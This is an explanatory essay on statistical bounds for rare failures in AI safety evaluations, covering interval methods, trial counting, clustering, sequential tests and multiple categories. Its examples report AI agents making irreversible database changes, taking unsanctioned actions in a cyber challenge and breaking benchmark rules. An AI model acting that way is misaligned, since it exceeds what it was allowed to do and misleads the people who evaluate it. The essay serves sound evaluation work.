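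Tony Cai's *One-sided confidence intervals in discrete distributions* (2005) gives an approximate bound designed for one-sided use, which corrects the normal approximation for the skew of the binomial distribution. Liu and Kott's *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) compared it with nine other methods, using samples of 30 and true rates from 0.1% to 99.9%. Cai's method and Liu and Kott's variant of an earlier method had coverage closest to 95% across the whole range.

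Their results seem to favour the Wilson method for safety work too. Its one-sided limits are systematically biased, and upper limits on small rates tend to cover the true rate more often than intended. This does not hold at every rate, however. With no failures in 30 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is 8.3%. If the true rate is just above 8.3%, the bound misses it 7.5% of the time. The miss rate falls to 1.2% as the true rate rises to 13.6%, the bound after one failure. It averages about 3.5% over this range, which is below the nominal 5%, but it exceeds 5% when the true rate is just above 8.3%.

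Cai's bound has a larger shortfall there. For 30 clean trials, the formula Liu and Kott give for it produces an upper bound of 6.5%, but a system with a true failure rate just above 6.5% would pass all 30 trials 13% of the time. Good coverage over the whole range of rates therefore doesn't make a method reliable for a clean result.

### The dispute over "exact" intervals

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval should have at least 95% coverage at every true rate or about 95% coverage on average. Agresti and Coull object that exact intervals tend to have too much coverage, and Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". With 20 trials and a true rate of 5%, for example, the Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate whenever the model fails three times or fewer, so its coverage is 98.4%, compared with 92.5% for the Wilson interval. The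 extra coverage makes the interval longer, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the added length and for the number of additional trials needed to offset it.

Three of the statisticians who commented on the Brown paper defended guaranteed coverage. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that if a method can't achieve exactly 95% coverage, too much is better than too little. They also showed that an interval can guarantee coverage without being as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval. An exact interval developed by Blyth, Still and Casella never has less than 95% coverage, and with 25 trials it is shorter on average than the Wilson interval when the true rate is below 10%.

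Brown and colleagues replied that, at other rates, these refined intervals can be 8% to 10% longer than the ones they recommend. They also pointed out that most statistical models only approximate reality, so coverage is approximate in any case. This applies to AI evaluations, whose trials are rarely perfectly independent. But an evaluator whose statistical model already introduces an unknown error has little reason to add a known error that makes the system look safer.

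The Clopper-Pearson interval is conservative partly because it splits its 5% error allowance in half, reserving 2.5% for surprisingly low results. With 20 trials and a true failure rate below 16.8%, even zero failures is too likely to count as surprisingly low, so that 2.5% goes unused. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, show that inverting a single two-sided test is less conservative than inverting two one-sided tests of half the size. But Thulin and Zwanzig (2017), in *Exact confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for parameters of discrete distributions*, found that with several popular methods for shorter exact intervals, lowering the confidence level doesn't always shorten the interval.

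After a clean result, the exact one-sided 95% bound is the lowest number a fixed rule can report while still guaranteeing 95% coverage, so it is not wastefully conservative. Suppose a method reports an upper bound U after n trials with no failures. If the true failure rate is just above U, the method is wrong every time the system gives a clean result, which happens with probability close to (1 − U)^n. To keep this probability at or below 5%, U must be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the exact one-sided bound.

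The same calculation shows that the Jeffreys limit is too low. For 20 clean trials it is 11.7%, and a system that fails slightly more often than that passes all 20 trials 8.4% of the time, against the nominal 2.5%. Brown and colleagues, who criticized exact intervals, noticed the resulting drop in coverage and proposed a corrected Jeffreys interval. When k = 0, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the same as the exact Clopper-Pearson limit. In their reply to the commentators, they said they saw no fundamental motivation for this correction, unlike their correction to the Wilson interval. The argument about U justifies it, because 1 − 0.025^(1/n) is the lowest limit that keeps the error at that end to 2.5%.

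### Which interval to use

For a table of many failure rates, the Wilson interval is the best default. It works for any count, has a closed formula, and its coverage is close to 95% on average. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* has such a table. On one coding benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on 71 of the 104 tasks it passed, and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. The Wilson intervals are 58.8% to 76.4% and 0% to 3.8%, so a reader can compare the two rates using the same method. According to the paper, the two models ran under different configurations, and no interval can correct for that.

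Other recent papers use the Wilson interval in the same way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for the safety rates of robot-control models, each tested on 200 episodes per set of tabletop tasks. Most of these models were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. For 40 unsafe episodes out of 200, the Wilson interval is 15.0% to 26.1%, and the Clopper-Pearson limits differ by less than half a percentage point. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for the share of unsafe responses from language models. D'Oro and colleagues recommend Wilson because the Wald interval collapses, but that doesn't favour Wilson over an exact interval, which doesn't collapse either.

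A reader can also use the two-sided 95% Wilson interval to check a safety claim based on zero observed failures. With seven or more trials, its upper end is above the exact one-sided 95% bound, so it is more cautious. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which tests software that checks whether an AI agent has finished its work, applies the formula to 209 deliberately broken cases, none of which the checker accepted. It reports an upper bound of 1.8% on the false acceptance rate; the exact one-sided bound is 1.4%.

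When an evaluator uses a test with no observed failures to claim that a failure rate is below some limit, she should use the exact one-sided bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a 3% limit, the exact bound requires 99 trials without a failure, while the one-sided Wilson bound requires 88. Running 88 trials instead of 99 raises the chance of passing a system that fails 3% of the time from 4.9% to 6.9%. Because the test is meant to catch such systems, running 11 fewer trials usually doesn't justify the added risk.

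*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which guarantee coverage, to bound the probability that a language model produces harmful output at 99% confidence. When none of the n samples is harmful, it uses a one-sided upper bound of 1 − 0.01^(1/n), or about 4.6/n. The paper also notes that the lower bound is then zero, so the test can't show that harmful output is possible at all. This limitation applies to every method here.

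A Bayesian interval is appropriate when the evaluator can defend the prior, for example with results from a closely related system, and states it in the report. Readers who disagree with the prior can then recalculate. The Jeffreys prior is a convention and doesn't represent knowledge about the system, so it can't justify a stronger safety claim by itself. After 100 trials with no failures, its one-sided 95% bound is 1.9%, compared with an exact bound of 2.95%, but a system that fails slightly more than 1.9% of the time would still pass all 100 trials about 15% of the time. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian bound after zero failures should therefore give the exact bound next to it, so that readers can see how much of the claim comes from the prior.

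## Deciding what counts as one trial

When an evaluation finds no failures, the upper bound depends only on the number of trials, n, so an evaluator who miscounts them gets a wrong bound whichever method she uses. A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so evaluators often run each test situation several times, which makes it harder to decide what counts as one trial.

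Suppose the evaluator extends the backup test to 10 scenarios, each with a different file server and a different reason for freeing up space, and runs the model 10 times on each. The model never deletes a backup. If she counts 100 trials, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 3.0%. If she counts 10 trials, one per scenario, it is 26%. Both figures are correct, but they bound different rates.

### The same scenarios again, or new ones

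She may want to make a claim about these 10 scenarios only. Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the model's failure rates on them, and let p̄ be their average, which is the rate she would find by running the same 10 scenarios endlessly. The binomial model assumes one common failure rate, and these ten rates may differ widely. The 3.0% bound holds anyway. The chance of a clean result is the product of the ten factors (1 − pᵢ)^10, and the logarithm of that product satisfies

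10 × [ln(1 − p₁) + … + ln(1 − p₁₀)] ≤ 100 × ln(1 − p̄),

because the logarithm is concave, so the average of ten logarithms is never above the logarithm of their average. The chance of a clean result is therefore at most (1 − p̄)^100, which is its value when all 100 trials have the same rate.

For example, suppose an evaluator runs each of ten scenarios 10 times. If the model fails 30% of the time on one scenario and never on the other nine, its average failure rate is 3%, and the chance of seeing no failures is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. If it fails 3% of the time on every scenario, the chance is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. Concentrated failures are easier to detect with a fixed list because the evaluator is certain to run the bad scenario 10 times.

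More often she wants to make a claim about similar scenarios that she did not write. Suppose a quarter of all such scenarios make the model delete a backup every time, and the rest never do. The average failure rate is 25%, but there is a 5.6% chance (0.75^10) that her ten scenarios all come from the harmless three quarters. In that case all 100 samples would be clean, and so would a thousand samples per scenario.

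The 26% bound covers this case. A scenario with failure rate p passes all 10 samples with probability (1 − p)^10, which is at most 1 − p. If μ is the average failure rate over all scenarios of this kind, a randomly chosen scenario passes with probability at most 1 − μ, and ten of them all pass with probability at most (1 − μ)^10. The worst case is the one in the example, where every scenario either always fails or never fails. If the rates are less extreme, the bound for new scenarios is between 3.0% and 26%.

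The argument requires the 10 scenarios to be independent draws from the wider population. Scenarios that one person wrote in an afternoon are probably more alike than independent draws would be, and no formula corrects for situations that person did not think of.

In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, performance on all potential questions similar to them. In these terms, the evaluator can claim a benchmark accuracy of at least 97% and a generalised accuracy of at least 74%. According to NIST's *New Report*, a public summary of the work, treating each question's score as an independent observation gives a valid interval for generalised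 accuracy but a needlessly wide one for benchmark accuracy. Running more trials per question can narrow the interval for generalised accuracy.

In *Bounded Loops*, the checkers accepted none of the 209 broken cases. The researchers then froze the checkers and broke the work in new ways, and the checkers wrongly accepted 23.3% of the new cases. Chance in the selection of cases does not explain all of this gap, because the researchers had used the original cases to repair the checkers. The same problem arises when a developer trains a model on the scenarios that an evaluator later uses to test it.

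### How much repeated samples are worth

To get a bound between 3.0% and 26%, the evaluator needs to know how strongly samples from the same scenario resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if every scenario has the same failure rate, and 1 if some scenarios always fail and the rest never do.

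Survey statisticians have long corrected for this kind of resemblance with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. For m samples per scenario it is

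1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of samples divided by the design effect. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the evaluator's 100 samples are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. Putting 52.6 trials into the exact formula gives a bound of 5.5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this substitution a first-order heuristic, because the design effect describes variances and not the probability of a clean result. The more principled method is the beta-binomial model, which treats each scenario's failure rate as a random draw from a Beta(a, b) distribution. The average rate is then μ = a/(a + b), and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that one scenario gives m clean samples is

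[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next sample is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. The factors rise towards 1 because every clean sample makes it more likely that the scenario is safe. The evaluator therefore learns less from later samples than from earlier ones.

For ρ = 0.1, a + b is 9. The evaluator raises the product to the power of 10, for the ten scenarios, and finds that the result equals 0.05 when μ is 4.2%. The table gives the results of both methods for 10 scenarios with 10 clean samples each.

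| ρ | Design effect | Effective samples | Bound from effective samples | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 27 | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 11 | 23.9% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The shortcut is the more cautious method in this example, but that isn't guaranteed for every design. The beta distribution is also an assumption. If instead some scenarios have a failure rate of zero and all the others share a single rate, a ρ of 0.1 gives a bound of 4.7% rather than 4.2%. Kaur recommends reporting both the exact interval for the actual counts and a beta-binomial interval, and advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which is defined only for whole numbers of trials.

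### Finding a value for ρ

A run with no failures gives no information about ρ. Every scenario has an observed failure rate of zero, so there is no variance between or within scenarios, and the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero. The usual correction for clustered data also fails. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which combine each score's deviation from the mean with the deviations of the other scores in its group. When all scores are the same, every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero and the interval has zero width, as the Wald interval does.

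The evaluator therefore has to estimate ρ from earlier data, such as a run in which another model failed on the same scenarios, or state an upper limit on ρ. The beta-binomial bound rises with ρ, so using an upper limit still gives a valid bound if the beta model fits.

Published values of ρ vary widely:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a ρ of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers were worth 407.
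- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of the questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ was between 0.872 and 0.914, and the whole benchmark was worth only about 130 independent questions.
- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The effective number of ratings per item can never exceed 1/ρ, however many times the researcher repeats the question.

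Tests with the same average score can have different values of ρ. NIST compares two sets of reasoning questions, one of word problems about small tables and one asking whether logical statements are valid. A group of models scored about 83% on each set. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question more consistently, and their scores varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator should take ρ from another test only if that test closely resembles her own.

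If she has no such data, she can use more scenarios and fewer samples of each. If she draws 100 scenarios independently and samples each once, every sample is an independent trial, even for a claim about new scenarios. Zero failures would then give an upper bound of 3.0% with no assumption about ρ. When scenarios are easy to write, this is the best use of 100 runs for estimating an average rate.

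### Tasks that fail only in some runs

Running each scenario once gives very little information about any particular scenario. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how much a single run misses. Nine models worked as agents on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, with between 8 and 32 runs of each task. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. In 2,128 runs, no model damaged the database in every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 of 16 runs.

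A single run often shows no damage even when the model sometimes causes damage on that task. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run of that task would be clean, meaning free of damage, 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance that all of them are clean below 5%. Among the models used to develop the test, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, and a single run of one of these was clean 80% of the time on average. For three models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, but that is based on only five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance.

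These averages include only combinations that produced damage at least once. A model that causes damage in 5% of runs has a 66% chance of causing none in eight runs, in which case it is left out. The true miss rate across all dangerous combinations is therefore probably higher than 80%. But Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage frequent but not certain, so the study can't show how common such tasks are in ordinary use.

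The study also shows how the denominator depends on the claim. None of the held-back models had a task that failed every time. If the claim is about the share of such tasks among combinations that cause damage, the denominator is 5 and the upper bound is 45.1%. If it is about all the combinations tested, the denominator is 60 and the upper bound is 4.9%.

The absence of tasks that always fail is some reason to think 26% is too pessimistic for the evaluator with 10 scenarios. Khurdi estimated ρ at 0.124 for all the development combinations, 0.212 for 100 others, and 0.306 for the seven of those 100 that produced damage. With a ρ of 0.3, the evaluator's bound is 6.8%. These estimates are uncertain. For the 13 damaging development combinations, the estimated variance between combinations was negative, which is impossible for a true variance, and Khurdi treats this as a sign that there was too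 little data to detect any difference.

### Counting failures and trials in the same unit

The numerator and denominator of a failure rate should count the same thing. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, a language model, describes a test with 328 harmful prompts. According to Kaur, the card reports that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. If each prompt is one trial, there are four failures in 328 trials, and the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09% by the exact method and 0.48% to 3.09% by Wilson's.

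Users receive responses, however, and there were 1,640. The card counts only prompts, so the number of harmful responses is unknown. If each flagged prompt had at least one harmful response, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. Kaur notes that about half the sampled responses in one flagged case were bad, so dividing 4 by 1,640 would understate the rate.

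The reverse error is to count individual actions in the numerator and runs in the denominator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times in an evaluation that it halted in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Each run is one trial, so the failure rate is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. Reporting 19/122, or 15.6%, as the failure rate would be wrong because 19/122 is the average number of unsanctioned actions per run.

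The 8.2% is an average over seven models that AISI ran different numbers of times. Claude Mythos 5 had 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the affected runs, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one other run, so a different mix of models would have given a different rate. The runs were also not fully independent, since AISI found that later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on the public internet. An unsanctioned action in one run could make such actions more likely in later runs, so the Wilson interval is probably too narrow.

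### Runs that cannot fail, and runs that do not finish

A run counts as a trial only if the failure could have happened in it. The 209 cases in *Bounded Loops* were all broken, so a checker could have wrongly accepted any of them. Adding 61 intact cases would leave the error count at zero, because a checker can't wrongly accept correct work, but it would lower the Wilson upper bound from 1.8% to 1.4%.

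When a safety test mixes risky and harmless prompts, or covers several kinds of harm, the bound for each category rests only on the prompts in that category. If half of 100 prompts ask about weapons and half about fraud, and no failures are observed, the bound for weapons rests on 50 trials and is 5.8%. Correcting for testing several categories would raise it further.

An evaluator should also decide which cases count before she sees the results. In *Bounded Loops*, the edit that breaks a piece of work determines its label, regardless of any checker's verdict. An evaluator could instead assume that any edit the checker didn't notice was harmless, and drop those cases. The paper proves that, for checkers that consist of a test suite, this drives the measured error rate to zero, because it removes exactly the cases the checker got wrong.

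Crashed and truncated runs raise the same problem. Khurdi counted a run as damage if it crashed after damaging the database. A run that crashed without causing damage counts as undamaged in the main figure and as damage in a separate, more cautious one. Khurdi did not count requests that never reached a model as runs. These rules made a large difference for one Mistral model on a task that involved reassigning customer cases. The model caused damage in 10 of 16 runs, but nine of those ten ended in an error. Excluding runs with errors would have changed the result to 1 of 7.

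Suppose that 6 of the evaluator's 100 runs hit a time limit before finishing. If she drops them, she has 94 trials with no failures and a bound of 3.1% for the 10 fixed scenarios, but that bound covers only runs that finish in time. Long runs may well be the ones in which the model tries unusual ways of freeing up space, so dropping them could hide failures. If she counts all six as failures, the exact one-sided bound is 11.5%. She should read the six transcripts first and, if she can't tell what the model would have done next, report both bounds.

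### One campaign is one trial

Many safety tests do not use a fixed list of prompts. In an adaptive red-team campaign, for example, an expert or automated attacker tries to make the model misbehave, choosing each attempt based on the previous responses. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is then one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because the messages are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting such messages as separate trials.

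One clean campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of such campaigns that would succeed. Ten clean campaigns give 26%, the same bound as ten clean scenarios. Campaigns count as separate trials only if each one starts from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and they share no information.

A clean campaign can still be strong evidence, because a skilled attacker is much more likely to find a problem than a single fixed prompt is. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented rates, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a clean campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a clean result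 would be only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model. The evaluator therefore needs to know both success rates. She can estimate the rate for unsafe models by running the campaign against a model known to be dangerous. Kaur says that AI developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

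## Choosing the number of trials and the stopping rule before the test

While planning a test, an evaluator can choose the number of trials, and she should also decide when the test will stop. If she lets the results influence when she stops, her 95% confidence interval may no longer have 95% coverage.

### From a limit of concern to a sample size

Suppose she wants to rule out that the model deletes backups in 1% or more of runs. That 1% is her limit of concern. She puts this limit in place of p in the equation for the exact one-sided bound, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and solves for n:

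n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

For a limit of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so she needs 299 clean trials.

| Limit of concern | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about half as many trials again, which is cheap compared with lowering the limit tenfold.

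Ruling out a low failure rate takes far fewer trials than estimating it precisely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 0.001% with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes ten million trials. About 300,000 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a rate that high.

The 95% confidence level is a choice, and Kaur instead derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, a clean result then has to be a hundred times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. This takes 915 clean trials if "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, and 9,204 if the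 rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. By this measure, 299 clean trials are weak evidence, because they are only 4.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

### False certification

A false certification is a clean result from a system whose true failure rate p is at or above the limit of concern. Its probability over n trials is (1 − p)^n. Kaur tabulates this probability for a range of sample sizes, including those of several public benchmarks.

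| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely cited test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts like these has a 59% chance of passing all 520. It would still have a 12% chance of passing the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 items. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, however, seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%.

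A test that is too small can also produce a result that looks like a discovery. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) studied how language models explain breakdowns in a software tool that was made to fail at random, at eight rates from 20% down to 0.01%. The hypothesis was that the explanations would get longer as breakdowns became rarer, and then collapse. At the three lowest rates, every combination of model and test condition had 50 trials, and none of the 90 combinations had a breakdown. The models had nothing to explain, and on a graph the missing explanations would have looked like the predicted collapse.

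Mao calls this an "empty-tail artifact". Fifty trials have a 95.1% chance of containing no breakdown when the rate is 0.1%, and a 99.5% chance when it is 0.01%. The 90 empty combinations are also less surprising than they seem, because combinations at the same rate shared a random seed. If that gave them the same schedule of breakdowns, there were only three independent schedules, and all three would be empty 92% of the time. Mao then forced one breakdown into each combination. When the models had to explain the breakdown immediately, their explanations levelled off at 17 to 19 words and did not collapse.

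An evaluator can check for this problem before the test by multiplying the planned number of trials by the limit of concern. If the product is well below 3, the test is likely to show zero failures even if the system's true failure rate is at the limit.

### Allowing one or two failures

A test that allows no failures often rejects systems that meet the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, fails the 299-trial test 45% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

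The evaluator can allow a few failures if she runs more trials. With one allowed failure, she needs the smallest n for which a model at the limit has at most a 5% chance of failing once or never:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05.

For a 1% limit, the answer is 473 trials. With two allowed failures it is 628.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 299 trials, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 473 trials, one allowed | Chance of passing: 628 trials, two allowed |
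|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86.1% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| 0.2% | 55.0% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 31.5% | 39.2% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

All three plans give the same protection against passing a model whose failure rate is at the limit. The larger plans need more trials but reject fewer acceptable models, so they are better when a wrong rejection would have serious consequences. If a model passes after deleting one backup in 473 runs, the evaluator can still say that the failure rate is below 1%, but she should report the deletion and find out why it happened.

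### Repeating a test until it passes

A 59-trial test with no failures allowed passes a model with a 5% failure rate 4.8% of the time. If the evaluator repeats the test whenever it fails, up to ten times, the chance that one of the attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.048)^10 = 39%.

A report that mentions only the successful attempt would give an upper bound of 5%, and readers could not detect the problem from its numbers. The same problem arises when a developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the first to pass. If all ten have a 5% failure rate, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes.

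An evaluator who expects to need several attempts can divide the error allowance among them. For ten attempts, each may have at most a 0.5% chance of passing a model whose failure rate is at the limit. Each attempt then needs 104 trials with no failures, and the overall chance of false certification is 4.7%. Reruns after faults such as a crashed file server do no harm if the evaluator decided beforehand which faults would void a run and those faults are unrelated to the model's behaviour. Kaur recommends that evaluators register their harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria in advance, which would also make undisclosed reruns easier to spot.

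### Checking the results as they come in

The evaluator may stop a zero-failure test at the first failure, because the model can no longer pass. This saves many trials on models that fail often. If the true failure rate is 1%, a 299-trial test ends after 95 trials on average.

Extending the test after a failure makes a model at the 1% limit more likely to pass. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473 to try to meet the one-failure plan. A model at the limit now passes 7.6% of the time. If she also continues to 628 after a second failure, it passes 9.3% of the time. Each plan is valid alone, but together they give the model three chances to pass. Zhou, Ye and colleagues point out in *CELEUS* that the same problem affects language model evaluations that keep updating a confidence interval until it is narrow enough. The interval may not achieve its claimed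 95% coverage because its width determines when the test ends.

With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, an evaluator can check the results after every trial and still control the error rates. She chooses a failure rate she wants to reject, say 1%, and one she would accept, say 0.1%. Her running score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results so far are at 0.1% than at 1%. Each clean trial adds ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905, and each failure subtracts ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.303. For 5% error rates on both sides, Wald's thresholds are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.944. The model passes when the score reaches the upper threshold and fails when it reaches the lower one.

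With no failures, the model passes after 326 trials. One failure raises the number of clean trials needed to pass by about 254, and two failures within the first 185 trials end the test with a fail. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 97.7% of the time, after 415 trials on average. Of the plans with a fixed number of trials, the smallest that passes this model at least 95% of the time uses 628, so the sequential test uses about a third fewer trials on average.

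Wald's thresholds are approximate, and a model with a 1% failure rate passes 5.1% of the time. Raising the upper threshold to ln 20, or 2.996, guarantees that such a model passes at most 5% of the time, but increases the required number of failure-free trials to 332.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to dangerous capabilities. They report that it takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. They also re-analysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones that reported a capability as absent had too few trials for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

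The saving is relative to a test with a fixed number of trials and the same false-pass and false-fail rates. A sequential test can't pass a model sooner than the zero-failure test does, because any rule that passes a model after fewer than 299 trials without a failure will pass a model whose true failure rate is 1% more than 5% of the time.

Sequential tests can also run long when the true rate lies between the two chosen rates. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) simulated Wald's test on normally distributed measurements, for which a fixed test with 5% error rates would need 44 observations. Wald's test averaged about 24 observations when the true value matched one of the two hypotheses and 42 when it was halfway between them, and the longest simulated run took 384. A modified test with similar error rates never takes more than 79 observations, and it averaged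 27 instead of 24 at the two hypotheses. An evaluator with a limited budget can also set a maximum number of trials in advance and count the test as failed if it reaches that number without a decision. This doesn't increase the chance of false certification.

### Confidence sequences

Unlike Wald's test, a confidence sequence doesn't require the evaluator to choose two rates. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each trial, and in 95% of repeated experiments all of them contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and report the latest interval.

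One way to build such a sequence is with an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the measure is at most 1, whatever stopping rule she uses. According to *CELEUS*, if she rejects the hypothesis when the measure reaches 1/α, the probability of ever rejecting it wrongly is at most α. For α = 5% the threshold is 20, hence the ln 20 in the corrected version of Wald's test.

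The number of clean trials needed to rule out 1% depends on the alternative against which the evaluator measures the evidence:

- If the alternative is a rate of exactly zero, the measure is 1/0.99^n, which reaches 20 after 299 clean trials. A single failure reduces it to zero for good, so this is the zero-failure test again.
- If the alternative is 0.1%, the measure reaches 20 after 332 clean trials and can recover from a failure.
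- If she averages evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%, the measure after a clean run is 1/[(n + 1) × 0.99^n], and it takes 984 clean trials.

An e-process averaged evenly over all possible failure rates can test every limit on the failure rate at once. After n trials with no failures, its 95% upper bound is 1 − [0.05/(n + 1)]^(1/n). For 299 trials, that is 2.9%, compared with 1.0% if the number of trials was fixed in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports a simulation in which e-processes detected real effects less often than a test planned for the same sample size. The review treats some loss of this kind as a general consequence of being free to stop at any time.

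Some confidence sequences are poor choices for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval that extends on each side of the observed rate by

√[ln(2 × log₂(2n)/0.05)/(2n)]

at 95% confidence. This distance depends only on n. It is as wide for a clean result as for a rate of 50%, so ruling out 1% takes about 32,300 clean trials. An evaluator who expects few failures should choose a sequence built from binomial probabilities.

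### Several categories at once

Suppose the evaluator tests 20 categories of harm with 50 prompts each and sees no failures. Taken alone, each category has an upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate. Whether she needs to correct for testing multiple categories depends on what she claims.

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 trials in each of 20 categories and plans to certify every category with no failures as having a failure rate of at most 5.8%. If all 20 true rates were just above 5.8%, each category would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the chance of wrongly certifying at least one would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance by the number of categories, which leaves 0.25% for each. This raises the upper bound after 50 trials with no failures to 1 − 0.0025^(1/50), or 11.3%. Bringing it back to 5.8% would take 100 trials per category, exactly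 twice as many, because 0.0025 is the square of 0.05.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulated 20 statistical tests and found a 64% chance of at least one false positive without a correction and about 5% with Bonferroni's. On average, the corrected tests found only 1.3 of three real effects. In a safety evaluation, such misses would leave some acceptable categories uncertified. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide both the Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities together.

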